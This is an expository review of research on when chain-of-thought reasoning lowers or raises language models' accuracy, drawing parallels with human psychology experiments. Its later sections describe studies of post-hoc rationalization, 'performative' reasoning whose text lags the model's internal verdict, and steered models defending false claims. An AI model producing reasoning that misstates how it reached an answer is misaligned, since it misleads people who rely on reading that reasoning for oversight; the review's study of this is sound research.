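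Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. Each question showed the model 15 valid strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings were valid and the rest had one wrong letter, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
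| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23 points. The other seven models lost 3.9 points on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't lose any. Several of the seven were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so the size of the effect depends heavily on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's drop appeared at three temperature settings and with two simpler sets of grammars, and disappeared only when the grammar was so simple that it made no mistakes with or without reasoning.

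In one failed attempt, GPT-4o lists which letters occur in which position, writes that all the examples have seven letters, and rejects a valid string because it has six. This length rule is easy to state and apply, but it is false, because nine of the 15 examples have only five or six letters.

A direct answer could instead draw on many weak cues at once, such as how often one letter follows another in the examples. If so, GPT-4o's direct answers may be closer to a weighted sum than its reasoned ones, though Liu and colleagues didn't fit weights to either. When they told GPT-4o to look for such letter pairs as it reasoned, its accuracy still reached only 68.4%.

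The 36-point drop in the table of tasks is the difference between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Liu and colleagues compared the two models because o1-preview's reasoning can't be switched off. On 440 of the questions, o1-preview got 57.7% right and GPT-4o got 94.0%. The models differ in more than reasoning, but GPT-4o got only 62.5% on the same questions when it reasoned, so most of the gap appears within GPT-4o alone.

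### Faces

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second film of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes of an unrelated task, half spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, and the others did something else. Everyone then had to pick the robber from eight similar faces. Of those who had written a description, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

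The effect is real but seems smaller than that. In 2014, more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment in a registered replication, fixing the procedure and analysis in advance. Describing the face lowered correct choices by about 16 percentage points. The drop was only about 4 points in another version, where people wrote the description straight after the film and then waited before seeing the faces.

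For the models, Liu and colleagues replaced the film with a generated photograph. The model had to find the same person among five other photographs. All five people matched the same description of race, gender, age, eye colour and hair, so describing these features couldn't identify the right one. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 66.0% to 54.6%, Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two open models also became less accurate, but even without reasoning they scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because they often replied that all the photographs showed the same person.

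These figures make the parallel with people look closer than it is. People choose from memory, and describing a face seems to interfere with what they remember. The model still has the original photograph in its input when it answers, so it doesn't rely on a memory that describing the face could disrupt.

The results of a variation of the test also fit the explanation badly. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 easier problems in which the candidate faces had different descriptions, such as red hair for one and grey for another. If reasoning does harm because words can't capture what distinguishes the faces, it should do less harm here. But reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, more than twice the drop on the harder problems. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the effect is general. It also suggests that something other than the limits of language lowers accuracy,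 such as the model using the images poorly once it has written a lot of text.

### A rule that is right 80% of the time

In 2013, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn to sort vehicles into two classes. A general feature predicted the class of most vehicles. People who had to explain each vehicle's class learned more slowly and made more mistakes than people who didn't, because they kept looking for a general rule.

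Liu and colleagues gave the models lists of ten vehicles with five features each:

- a description that suggests a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers", which matched the class 80% of the time
- the transmission, the seat covers and the number of doors, which had nothing to do with the class
- a licence plate, which was different for every vehicle

The model classified one vehicle at a time and learned after each guess whether it was right. It then went through the same vehicles again in a new order, until it got a whole round right or had completed 15 rounds. All its earlier guesses and the feedback on them stayed in its prompt, so from the second round on it could look up any vehicle by its plate and copy the right answer.

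| Model | Rounds needed, direct | Rounds needed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had the whole list right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it did better in the first round, when it had nothing to look up and a general rule was the best it could use. After that it stayed at about eight correct answers out of ten, even in the fifteenth round.

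The climate rule also gets eight out of ten vehicles right. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning tied GPT-4o to this rule even though the exact answers were in its prompt. They report how many vehicles it got right but not which ones, so its mistakes may not all have been on the exceptions to the rule. If they were, its reasoned judgments were almost perfectly formula-like, with all the weight on one cue, and it made the opposite mistake to the people in Kuncel and colleagues' hiring research, who see too many exceptions. It would have kept to the formula even for the two vehicles in ten where its prompt contained the equivalent of a note about a broken leg.

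A preference for general rules can't be the whole explanation, though. In another version, Liu and colleagues replaced the plates with a "license plate type", which was 0 for every vehicle in one class and 1 for every vehicle in the other. A general rule based on this type would therefore classify every vehicle correctly. GPT-4o learned the lists in 1.8 rounds on average when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it failed to learn 29 of 30 lists within seven rounds.

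Perhaps the difference arises because a feature such as climate gives a model something to reason about, while a bare 0 or 1 does not. In a published example, GPT-4o associates "Class A" with commercial vehicles and so considers whether a vehicle that drives in jungles is built for heavy commercial use, although the classes in the task had no such meaning. Wilson explained the poster choices similarly, arguing that people who give reasons shift weight to whatever is easy to talk about.

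GPT-4o could use the plates in its reasoning when instructed to. When told only to focus on the plate, it learned 11 of 30 lists. When told to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it learned 14 of 15, in 3.6 rounds on average. With both instructions, it got every list right in the second round, as it also did without reasoning. Reasoning therefore hurt performance in this task because of what the model reasoned about, and adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to change that.

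### An answer that is a sum

Choosing an apartment is the task most similar to the loan decisions. In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis showed people 48 statements about four apartments, with each statement shown for four seconds. Some then thought about which apartment was best, while others did a distracting task. The distracted group chose better. Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought handles many cues better than conscious thought does.

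This finding has not replicated well. Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2015 with a large group of participants and found no advantage from distraction. In an accompanying meta-analysis, they found that the evidence for an advantage came mainly from small studies, which is typical when an effect looks real only because journals prefer positive results.

Liu and colleagues gave the models much more to consider. They wrote four statements, from very good to bad, about each of 80 aspects of an apartment, and had GPT-4o rate how much each statement would matter to an average tenant, on a scale from −5 to 5. They drew one statement per aspect for each apartment, and the best of four apartments was the one whose statements had the highest average rating. According to the prompt, the model also received the tenant's likes and dislikes, so it had already been told what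 each statement was worth.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with reasoning. Each row covers 100 sets of apartments. The gap is the difference in average rating between the best apartment and the second best.

| Gap | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 47 → 45 | 50 → 62 | 35 → 50 | 42 → 6 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 57 → 56 | 62 → 72 | 57 → 58 | 44 → 5 |
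| 0.5 to 1 | 80 → 87 | 81 → 95 | 72 → 84 | 43 → 20 |

Llama's collapse is weak evidence about its judgment, because it often failed to give any answer after reasoning. Both Claude models improved at every level of difficulty, and GPT-4o improved when the gap was large. Liu and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that the models added up the importance of the features. Of the six tasks, this is the clearest case of a model judging by written calculation.

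The calculation was only approximate, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the closest sets was 62%. An exact sum would have given the right answer every time, because an average gap of 0.1 over 80 aspects is a difference of 8 points in the total.

Adding up the scores helped because the right answer was defined as the apartment with the highest total. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding up is a good way to choose an apartment. Liu and colleagues point out that a nearby grocery store matters more to a tenant who has a kitchen, but their scoring leaves out such combinations. A model that noticed them would have gained nothing and might have scored lower.

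Reasoning seems to have pushed the models towards applying an explicit rule to the cues in both the vehicle and the apartment task. This raised accuracy on the apartment task, where a weighted sum of the cues always identifies the best apartment, and lowered it on the vehicle task, where the climate rule is wrong about one vehicle in five.

Liu and colleagues attribute the apartment result to memory, since people can't hold 48 statements in mind but a model can reread them all. That may be true, but if Nieuwenstein and colleagues are right, thinking probably didn't harm people's choices either, so there is no difference between people and models to explain in this case.

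### Contradictions and water levels

In the fourth task, people had to recognise contradictions. For example, "If the kettle is on, then it is always the case that the water gets hot" contradicts "The kettle is on, but it is not the case that the water gets hot". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people missed more contradictions if they first had to explain how both statements could be true.

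Liu and colleagues built 3,216 questions of this kind, half of them with a real contradiction. They used two reasoning prompts, one that just asked for reasoning and one that asked the model to explain why the second statement could be true, as in the human experiment. The two prompts gave similar results, which they averaged. On the largest set of questions, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 62.7% to 58.8%.

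The suggested reason for the gains is that the models' training data includes a great deal of formal logic, while the human participants had no training in it. This doesn't explain why two of the five models got worse. The models that gained most had scored close to chance when they answered directly, so they had the most room to improve.

In the water task, the solver sees a picture of two glasses of different shapes, one partly full, and judges how full the other must be for both to start spilling at the same angle. Schwartz and Black found in 1999 that people answer such questions better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they think in words. The models chose among four marks on the empty glass. They got 35% to 42% right when answering directly and 31% to 40% with reasoning, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues argue that a model has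 no better method for reasoning to displace, because it has never handled a glass. But with 100 problems per model, the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### How unusual are these tasks?

Anyone who tests enough tasks will find some on which reasoning lowers accuracy. To check whether using psychology to choose tasks had worked better than choosing at random, Liu and colleagues used 378 comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, covering 14 models and many standard benchmarks. The comparisons came from Sprague and colleagues, who had found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems. Liu and colleagues drew 50 comparisons at random, the same number as in their own six tasks, and repeated this 100,000 times. None of the draws had as large an average drop in accuracy as their own results, and only 11 had as many drops.

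The average drop in this test is much smaller than the headline figures. The tables list accuracy with and without reasoning for 47 of the 50 comparisons, all except the three from the vehicle task. Across those 47, reasoning lowers accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, because large gains on contradictions nearly cancel the losses elsewhere. This result is unusual only because reasoning tends to raise accuracy on standard benchmarks.

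The losses also include Llama's missing apartment choices and the comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o. Excluding these four leaves 43 comparisons with an average gain of 2.8 points. The number of drops, 27 out of 47 comparisons, is more robust evidence. But the bootstrap treats all the comparisons as independent, and 15 of them come from the same five models judging contradictions.

The human experiments helped researchers find tasks on which reasoning helps models less than usual, and two or three on which it made 2024 models much less accurate. They are less useful for explaining what causes these effects.

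### Right answers from wrong rules

With the strings and the vehicles, but not the faces, the model has to learn from examples in its prompt, and reasoning goes wrong when the model puts what it has learned into words. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this situation on a larger scale in *The Curse of CoT*. They tested 16 models on nine datasets in which every example follows the same rule and the rule can be stated exactly. The problems involve transforming grids of symbols, lists of numbers, or sentences in artificial languages. On average, direct answers were right about 30% of the time and reasoned answers about 25%. In the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, more examples made the gap wider.

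They then tried to separate the possible causes. One is that a chain of thought puts several hundred words between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the examples' influence. To test this, they had models write irrelevant text before answering, such as up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. In another test, they placed the model's own reasoning before the examples and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was higher than with normal reasoning but still lower than with no reasoning.

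On two datasets, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The content of the reasoning must therefore have contributed to the drop, along with distance.

To locate that damage, Zheng and colleagues tested the two steps of the task separately. They asked models to state the rule behind a set of examples, and they gave models the correct rule to apply. The models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, a dataset with a small artificial language, the models managed both steps for only 5.3% of the problems but answered 16.7% correctly when they reasoned normally. Many of those correct answers must therefore have come after a wrong rule.

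Zheng and colleagues explain this with two kinds of inference. Explicit inference is the rule that the model writes down and applies, and implicit inference is whatever lets it answer correctly without writing out any reasoning. They argue that both contribute to the answer after a chain of thought, and that implicit inference often makes the answer correct when the written rule is wrong. To test this, they looked at the questions that the model answered correctly after a chain of thought. On a dataset of number lists, cases where the written rule was wrong but the model's direct answer had been right were 7.5 times as common as the reverse. On MiniSCAN, they were 3.6 times as common.

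The count is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. A model may reach the same right answer in different ways when it answers directly and when it reasons first, and the experiment has no measure of the implicit process during reasoning. Still, the explanation plausibly accounts for GPT-4o's performance on the letter strings. Its direct answers show that it had picked up a lot about each grammar, and the rules it wrote down were mostly worse than that implicit knowledge.

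Long reasoning could help a model test a rule and replace it if it fails. On three of the datasets, Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% correct, and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from the same developer, averaged 26.5%. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did worse than all four ordinary models.

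This part of the result is dated. One of the nine datasets is ARC, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.5% of the puzzles in this original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. The score shows that current models can infer such rules, but not how much of their success is due to reasoning, because there is no direct-answer score to compare it with.

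### Patient records

Most judgments that matter in practice rely on messier cues than letters or grids. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real medical text in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing diseases, extracting facts from records and answering patients' questions. They prompted each model for the answer alone and, separately, for a step-by-step analysis before the answer. With the analysis, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 44.8 to 43.3. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

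However, many of these were reasoning models, which reason before replying to either prompt, so the second prompt makes them analyse the case twice. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because users can switch off their built-in reasoning. Wu and colleagues ran them on each prompt with reasoning on and off.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, answer only | Reasoning off, analysis requested | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, analysis requested |
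|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Switching reasoning on raised all four models' scores, by 1.7 to 6.1 points with the answer-only prompt. Asking for an analysis in the reply lowered their scores, whether or not the model had already reasoned. The paper's title therefore overstates the findings. The results are evidence against asking for that analysis, but for these models they favour the kind of reasoning that developers now train into them.

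Some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than worse judgment. The scoring programs require answers in a fixed format, and for extraction tasks a model has to give a finding with all its details. A long analysis leaves more opportunities to break the format. For a later analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that had given a valid response in more than 90% of cases with the analysis prompt, which implies that some models had not reached that rate.

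But the content also matters. For four of the models, Wu and colleagues sorted the cases by the length of the written analysis and compared the scores with direct answers to the same cases. The relative loss grew with the length of the analysis, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common finding that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. That finding is less informative than Wu and colleagues' comparison because models write more about harder problems, so accuracy could fall at great lengths even if the length did no harm. Difficulty could still contribute to Wu and colleagues' result if analysis is particularly unhelpful for hard cases.

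The loss was smaller when the analysis kept to the medical concepts in the record. Another model checked the analyses for errors and found claims unsupported by the record or by medical knowledge in 7.7% of GPT-4o's analyses and about a quarter of Llama 3.3 70B's. A doctor who reviewed some of the cases noticed that models treated patients' past illnesses as current. This mistake adds a false cue to the case, so even a model that weighted the cues perfectly would misjudge the patient.

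### Newer models

Given the Qwen3 results, harm from reasoning may have been mostly a problem of older models and simple prompts. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for harm on easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. Switching reasoning on raised the accuracy of all five Qwen3 models they tested by 1.4 to 4.8 points, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.9 points. When they divided the questions by answer type, they found only limited evidence that reasoning significantly harmed the Qwen3 models. The main drawback was length, as the Qwen3 models used well over 1,000 tokens on a typical question.

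These questions were unlikely to reveal the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues found. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a general question only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, had answered it correctly eight times out of eight, so the models they tested mostly scored above 95% without reasoning. None of the questions required learning a pattern from examples. Even so, they generated 128 responses per model and found a few questions on which the models reliably did worse with reasoning. The model typically reached the right answer early and then abandoned it.

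Work on small models suggests that such second thoughts help more with mathematics than with some logic questions. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. They used GPT-4o to find mistakes in the written reasoning, then checked how often a model reached the right answer despite a mistake. On mathematics problems, the reasoning models did so 40.8% of the time and the ordinary ones 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that they describe as pattern matching, the figures were 11.1% for the reasoning models and 24.5% for the ordinary ones. A model may get no sign that it has misread an argument, whereas a wrong step in a calculation often leads to an impossible result, which gives the model a reason to go back.

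The newest results are mixed even within a single model. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand people in persuasion scenarios, reasoning lowered the scores of three Qwen3.5 models on questions about beliefs by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. On questions about intentions, the middle-sized model dropped from 73.75% to 66.5%. On another part of the test, reasoning raised the two larger models' scores by 5.5 and 7.75 points. *PerSo*'s explanation is that reasoning helps when the text is ambiguous and adds little when the text more or less states the answer. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on similar tasks.

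Reasoning doesn't always help with ambiguous questions, however. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what other people know and believe, and reports that models responded to ambiguous ones with long searches and harmful self-corrections. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one. They were harder to mislead when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options.

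## Does the reasoning shape the judgment or justify one already made?

A model is rationalizing when it starts from the answer options and looks for a way to justify one. Readers can sometimes see this in the text, but usually they can't, so researchers use other tests. They try to read the answer from the model's internal state before it writes anything, cut the reasoning short or falsify it, restart the model from different points in the text, or give it new information after it has made its judgment.

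### Reading the answer in advance

While a language model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these states, like the ones Laubrock used. To look for a verdict formed before the reasoning, researchers take the state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole case but written nothing, and train a probe to predict the answer the model will give after reasoning.

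Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a behavior was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Using 500 training questions per task, the researchers calculated the average state before a "yes" and the average state before a "no", then subtracted one from the other. The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's state aligns with the resulting direction.

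The table shows the results for the largest Qwen model. The AUC measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will answer "yes" or "no".

| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | .998 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2 | 87.0 |
| Sport | .961 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
| Logic | .778 | 78.4 | 88.6 |

The reasoning looks most like rationalization on the social judgments. For all five models, the probe predicted these judgments almost perfectly, and reasoning changed accuracy by less than three points. The probe also detected the model's own judgment, not just the correct answer. One model got 86% of the questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answers would have had an AUC of about .86 for it. On logic, the probe's AUC ranged from .69 to .88 across the five models, so the reasoning seems to have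 contributed more to the answers.

The anachronisms complicate this. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 12 points, so at least 12% of its direct answers must have differed from its reasoned ones. Yet the probe could read the reasoned answers in advance almost without error. The internal state apparently held information that the model didn't use when it answered directly, and writing may have helped bring it out. (The direct prompt used the same worked examples but left out their reasoning, which could account for some of the difference.)

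Probes also have a more basic problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that they test whether information is present in the internal state, whether or not the model uses it. In the loan example, the state at the end of the prompt presumably represents each applicant's income, history and tenure. A probe like this one computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so it could learn the right weights for the three cues and predict the outcome of a calculation that the model hasn't started. So even when a probe can predict the answer, the model may not have reached a verdict yet.

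### Pushing the verdict

Steering can test whether the model uses the direction that a probe has found. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's internal state while it writes, and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues found that steering changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence.

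In other cases, the steered model stated correct facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. These cases are better evidence that the answer can bypass the reasoning. But Cox and colleagues steered every token, including the answer, so the steering may have changed the final word directly. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, although they could partly predict its answers.

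Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue more broadly, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, that a single internal dimension controls many kinds of judgment and the reasons given for them. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements, including one that abortion should be legal, and looked for the direction along which its internal states varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated .89 with the model's decision. The direction also separated true from false claims about the order of the alphabet, and shifting the model's internal states along it changed how positively the model rated news headlines. They call it the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine "this is good" with "this is true".

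They then steered the model along the axis while it reasoned. The model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, steering towards "no" made it describe their differences, and steering towards "yes" made it describe how biologists classify them together. On debatable topics, 67% of the arguments remained sound under the strongest steering in one direction, and 37% in the other. Steering made false but coherent reasoning more common in all eight models tested.

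Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is subordinate to the model's evaluation. Their experiments do show that a steered model can produce reasons for a given answer, and that these reasons can be good enough to pass for an honest argument. It is unclear whether models do this without steering. In the dictionary example, the false premise also leads logically to the false answer, so steering may have changed the answer through the reasoning rather than directly. When the model answered before explaining, steering still changed its answers, though somewhat less strongly. Steering therefore worked without prior reasoning, but reasoning first didn't prevent the effect and may have added to it.

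A single evaluative dimension doesn't show that a model judges by formula. The bank's scorecard uses a weighted sum to reduce each applicant to one number, but the loan officer who rejects every income below 4 also ends up with one number per applicant. To tell which of the two a model resembles, one would have to vary the cues and measure how far each one moves the model along the dimension.

### Cutting or falsifying the text

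In a simpler test, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. They also rewrote the reasoning to include a mistake and point to the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, every model then changed its answer more than half the time.

The results from the three dots and the falsified text are compatible, although the first, taken alone, suggests that the reasoning has no effect on the answer and the second suggests that the model follows it. If applicant A has the better income and the better history, either fact is enough to choose A, so striking one from the file changes nothing, even if the loan officer considered both. Removing the reasoning shows whether the model needs it to reach that answer, while falsifying it shows whether the model would follow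 it against its own initial judgment. However, a model seldom encounters a mistake that someone else has put in its reasoning.

Cutting the text at different points also shows when an answer becomes fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at many points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its internal states up to that point, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

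On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, the probes and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose as the text grew longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was .42 on MMLU-Redux and .01 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was .44 and .23, so that model's written reasoning lagged behind its internal state even on the hard questions.

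Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but doesn't say so. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose among four explanations of the term "New World Order". A probe gave one option more than 90% from the beginning, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This is wasteful, and it misleads anyone who takes the text as a record of the model's doubts. Still, the text can be a real check on a conclusion it hasn't yet stated, so this isn't quite rationalization.

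### First impressions

A loan officer may lean towards applicant A after one glance at the files, then go through all the cues and choose A. Someone watching her face during that first glance could have predicted her decision. She might still have changed her mind if she had found a note in the file that A's employer had closed down.

Suppose an officer's first impression is right for 95% of files and her check catches every mistake. Her first impression then predicts 95% of her decisions, but all of them are right because of the check. If a second officer has equally accurate first impressions but only defends them, they predict all of her decisions, and 95% of those decisions are right. The two officers differ on only one file in twenty, so a test has to look at the cases where the first impression was wrong. By this standard, the social judgments in Cox and colleagues' experiment resemble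 the second officer's decisions, since the probe predicted nearly all of the answers and reasoning hardly improved them.

Boppana and colleagues give an example that resembles the first officer. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions treat the line differently. Its text and the probe's prediction then both changed to another answer. Someone who stopped at the 90% reading would have concluded that the model had already made its judgment and was only justifying it.

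Such reversals must be fairly rare on easy questions, because ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. But average accuracy can stay high even if stopping early causes errors in the few cases where checking matters most, as with the broken leg.

### Restarting from each step

Resampling measures the effect of a reasoning step without probes or planted mistakes. The researcher takes a finished chain of thought, goes back to a given step, and lets the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in the original answer estimates how likely that answer was at that point. Suppose 25 of 50 continuations choose applicant B when the model resumes just before the sentence saying that B's repayment record stands out, and 40 of 50 choose B when it resumes just after. The sentence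 raises the estimated probability of B by .3, from .5 to .8.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the step's advantage, and calls a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than .1. Two estimates from 50 continuations each can easily differ by .1 by chance, so the researchers look for changes in the probability that last for many steps.

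They applied the method to 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged each story twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it.

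The 58% is direct evidence that reasoning influences moral judgments. In these responses, something the model happened to write made one verdict clearly more likely, and the model could have reached the opposite verdict if it had written something else. This influence is not entirely good for anyone who wants formula-like judgments, because a fixed rule would give the same verdict whatever the model happened to write.

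The drop to 15% is harder to interpret. If 48 of 50 continuations already end in the same answer, no step can raise that share by more than four points, which is too little to count as consequential. A hint that makes the answer predictable therefore almost guarantees that few steps will qualify. The model may have adopted the answer at once and then defended it, or it may have reasoned afresh each time that whoever gave the hint was probably right. Resampling can't distinguish these possibilities, because each continuation includes new reasoning.

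The same limit affects calculations. If the model has the bank's weights and works out 6.4 for A and 6.2 for B in every continuation, A is certain from the start and no step has any advantage, even though the answer may depend entirely on the sums. A step can be necessary and still have zero advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues make this point themselves with a logical formula that a strong model always solves.

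Du and colleagues are less careful when they apply the method to mathematics. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode on, the model was more likely than not at every step to reach the right answer, compared with 24% with thinking off. They write that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the estimate for the first step comes from continuations that contain all of the reasoning, so it shows only that the model reliably solves the problem when it reasons. Their finding about mistakes is more informative. Only 1 to 3% of wrong answers were likely from the start with thinking off, and 12% with it on, so most of these errors arose during the reasoning.

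A reader can't easily pick out the steps that matter. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the outcome, but the second led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked several language models to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone. Even the best model scored far below the limit set by noise in the estimates of each step's effect, especially when the final answer was correct.

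### Reasoning against an association

If reasoning only defended first impressions, it would leave biases where they were. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations. The model receives a mixed list of words about careers and families, for example, and has to put one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each word. The score is

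bias = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

so an even division gives 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one gives 1. The table shows averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | .41 | .13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .59 | .18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .52 | .49 |
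| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Claude made the stereotyped choice for 79% of the words without reasoning and 59% with it, so reasoning changed some of its choices.

Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral but which tend to occur near unpleasant and pleasant words respectively. Reasoning did not significantly change how any of the models paired them. Claude and o3 may therefore have applied a rule against stereotyping that their developers had trained into them. They could have followed it from the first sentence, or noticed a stereotyped answer and replaced it. They may also have recognised the test and divided the names evenly,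 in which case the same association could return in a less obvious task. Gemini and Llama show that reasoning alone isn't enough, as do the models that questioned an impossible statistic but still gave it weight.

### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" and start again. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million chains of thought from models solving mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to find where a model switched strategies, which happened in about 6% of the chains.

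In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's main model, a small version of Qwen2.5, chains with a shift led to a correct answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. This exaggerates the gap, because about 83% of the shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. The gap shrank to about 8 points among chains for the same problem, and there was no reliable difference for the crosswords.

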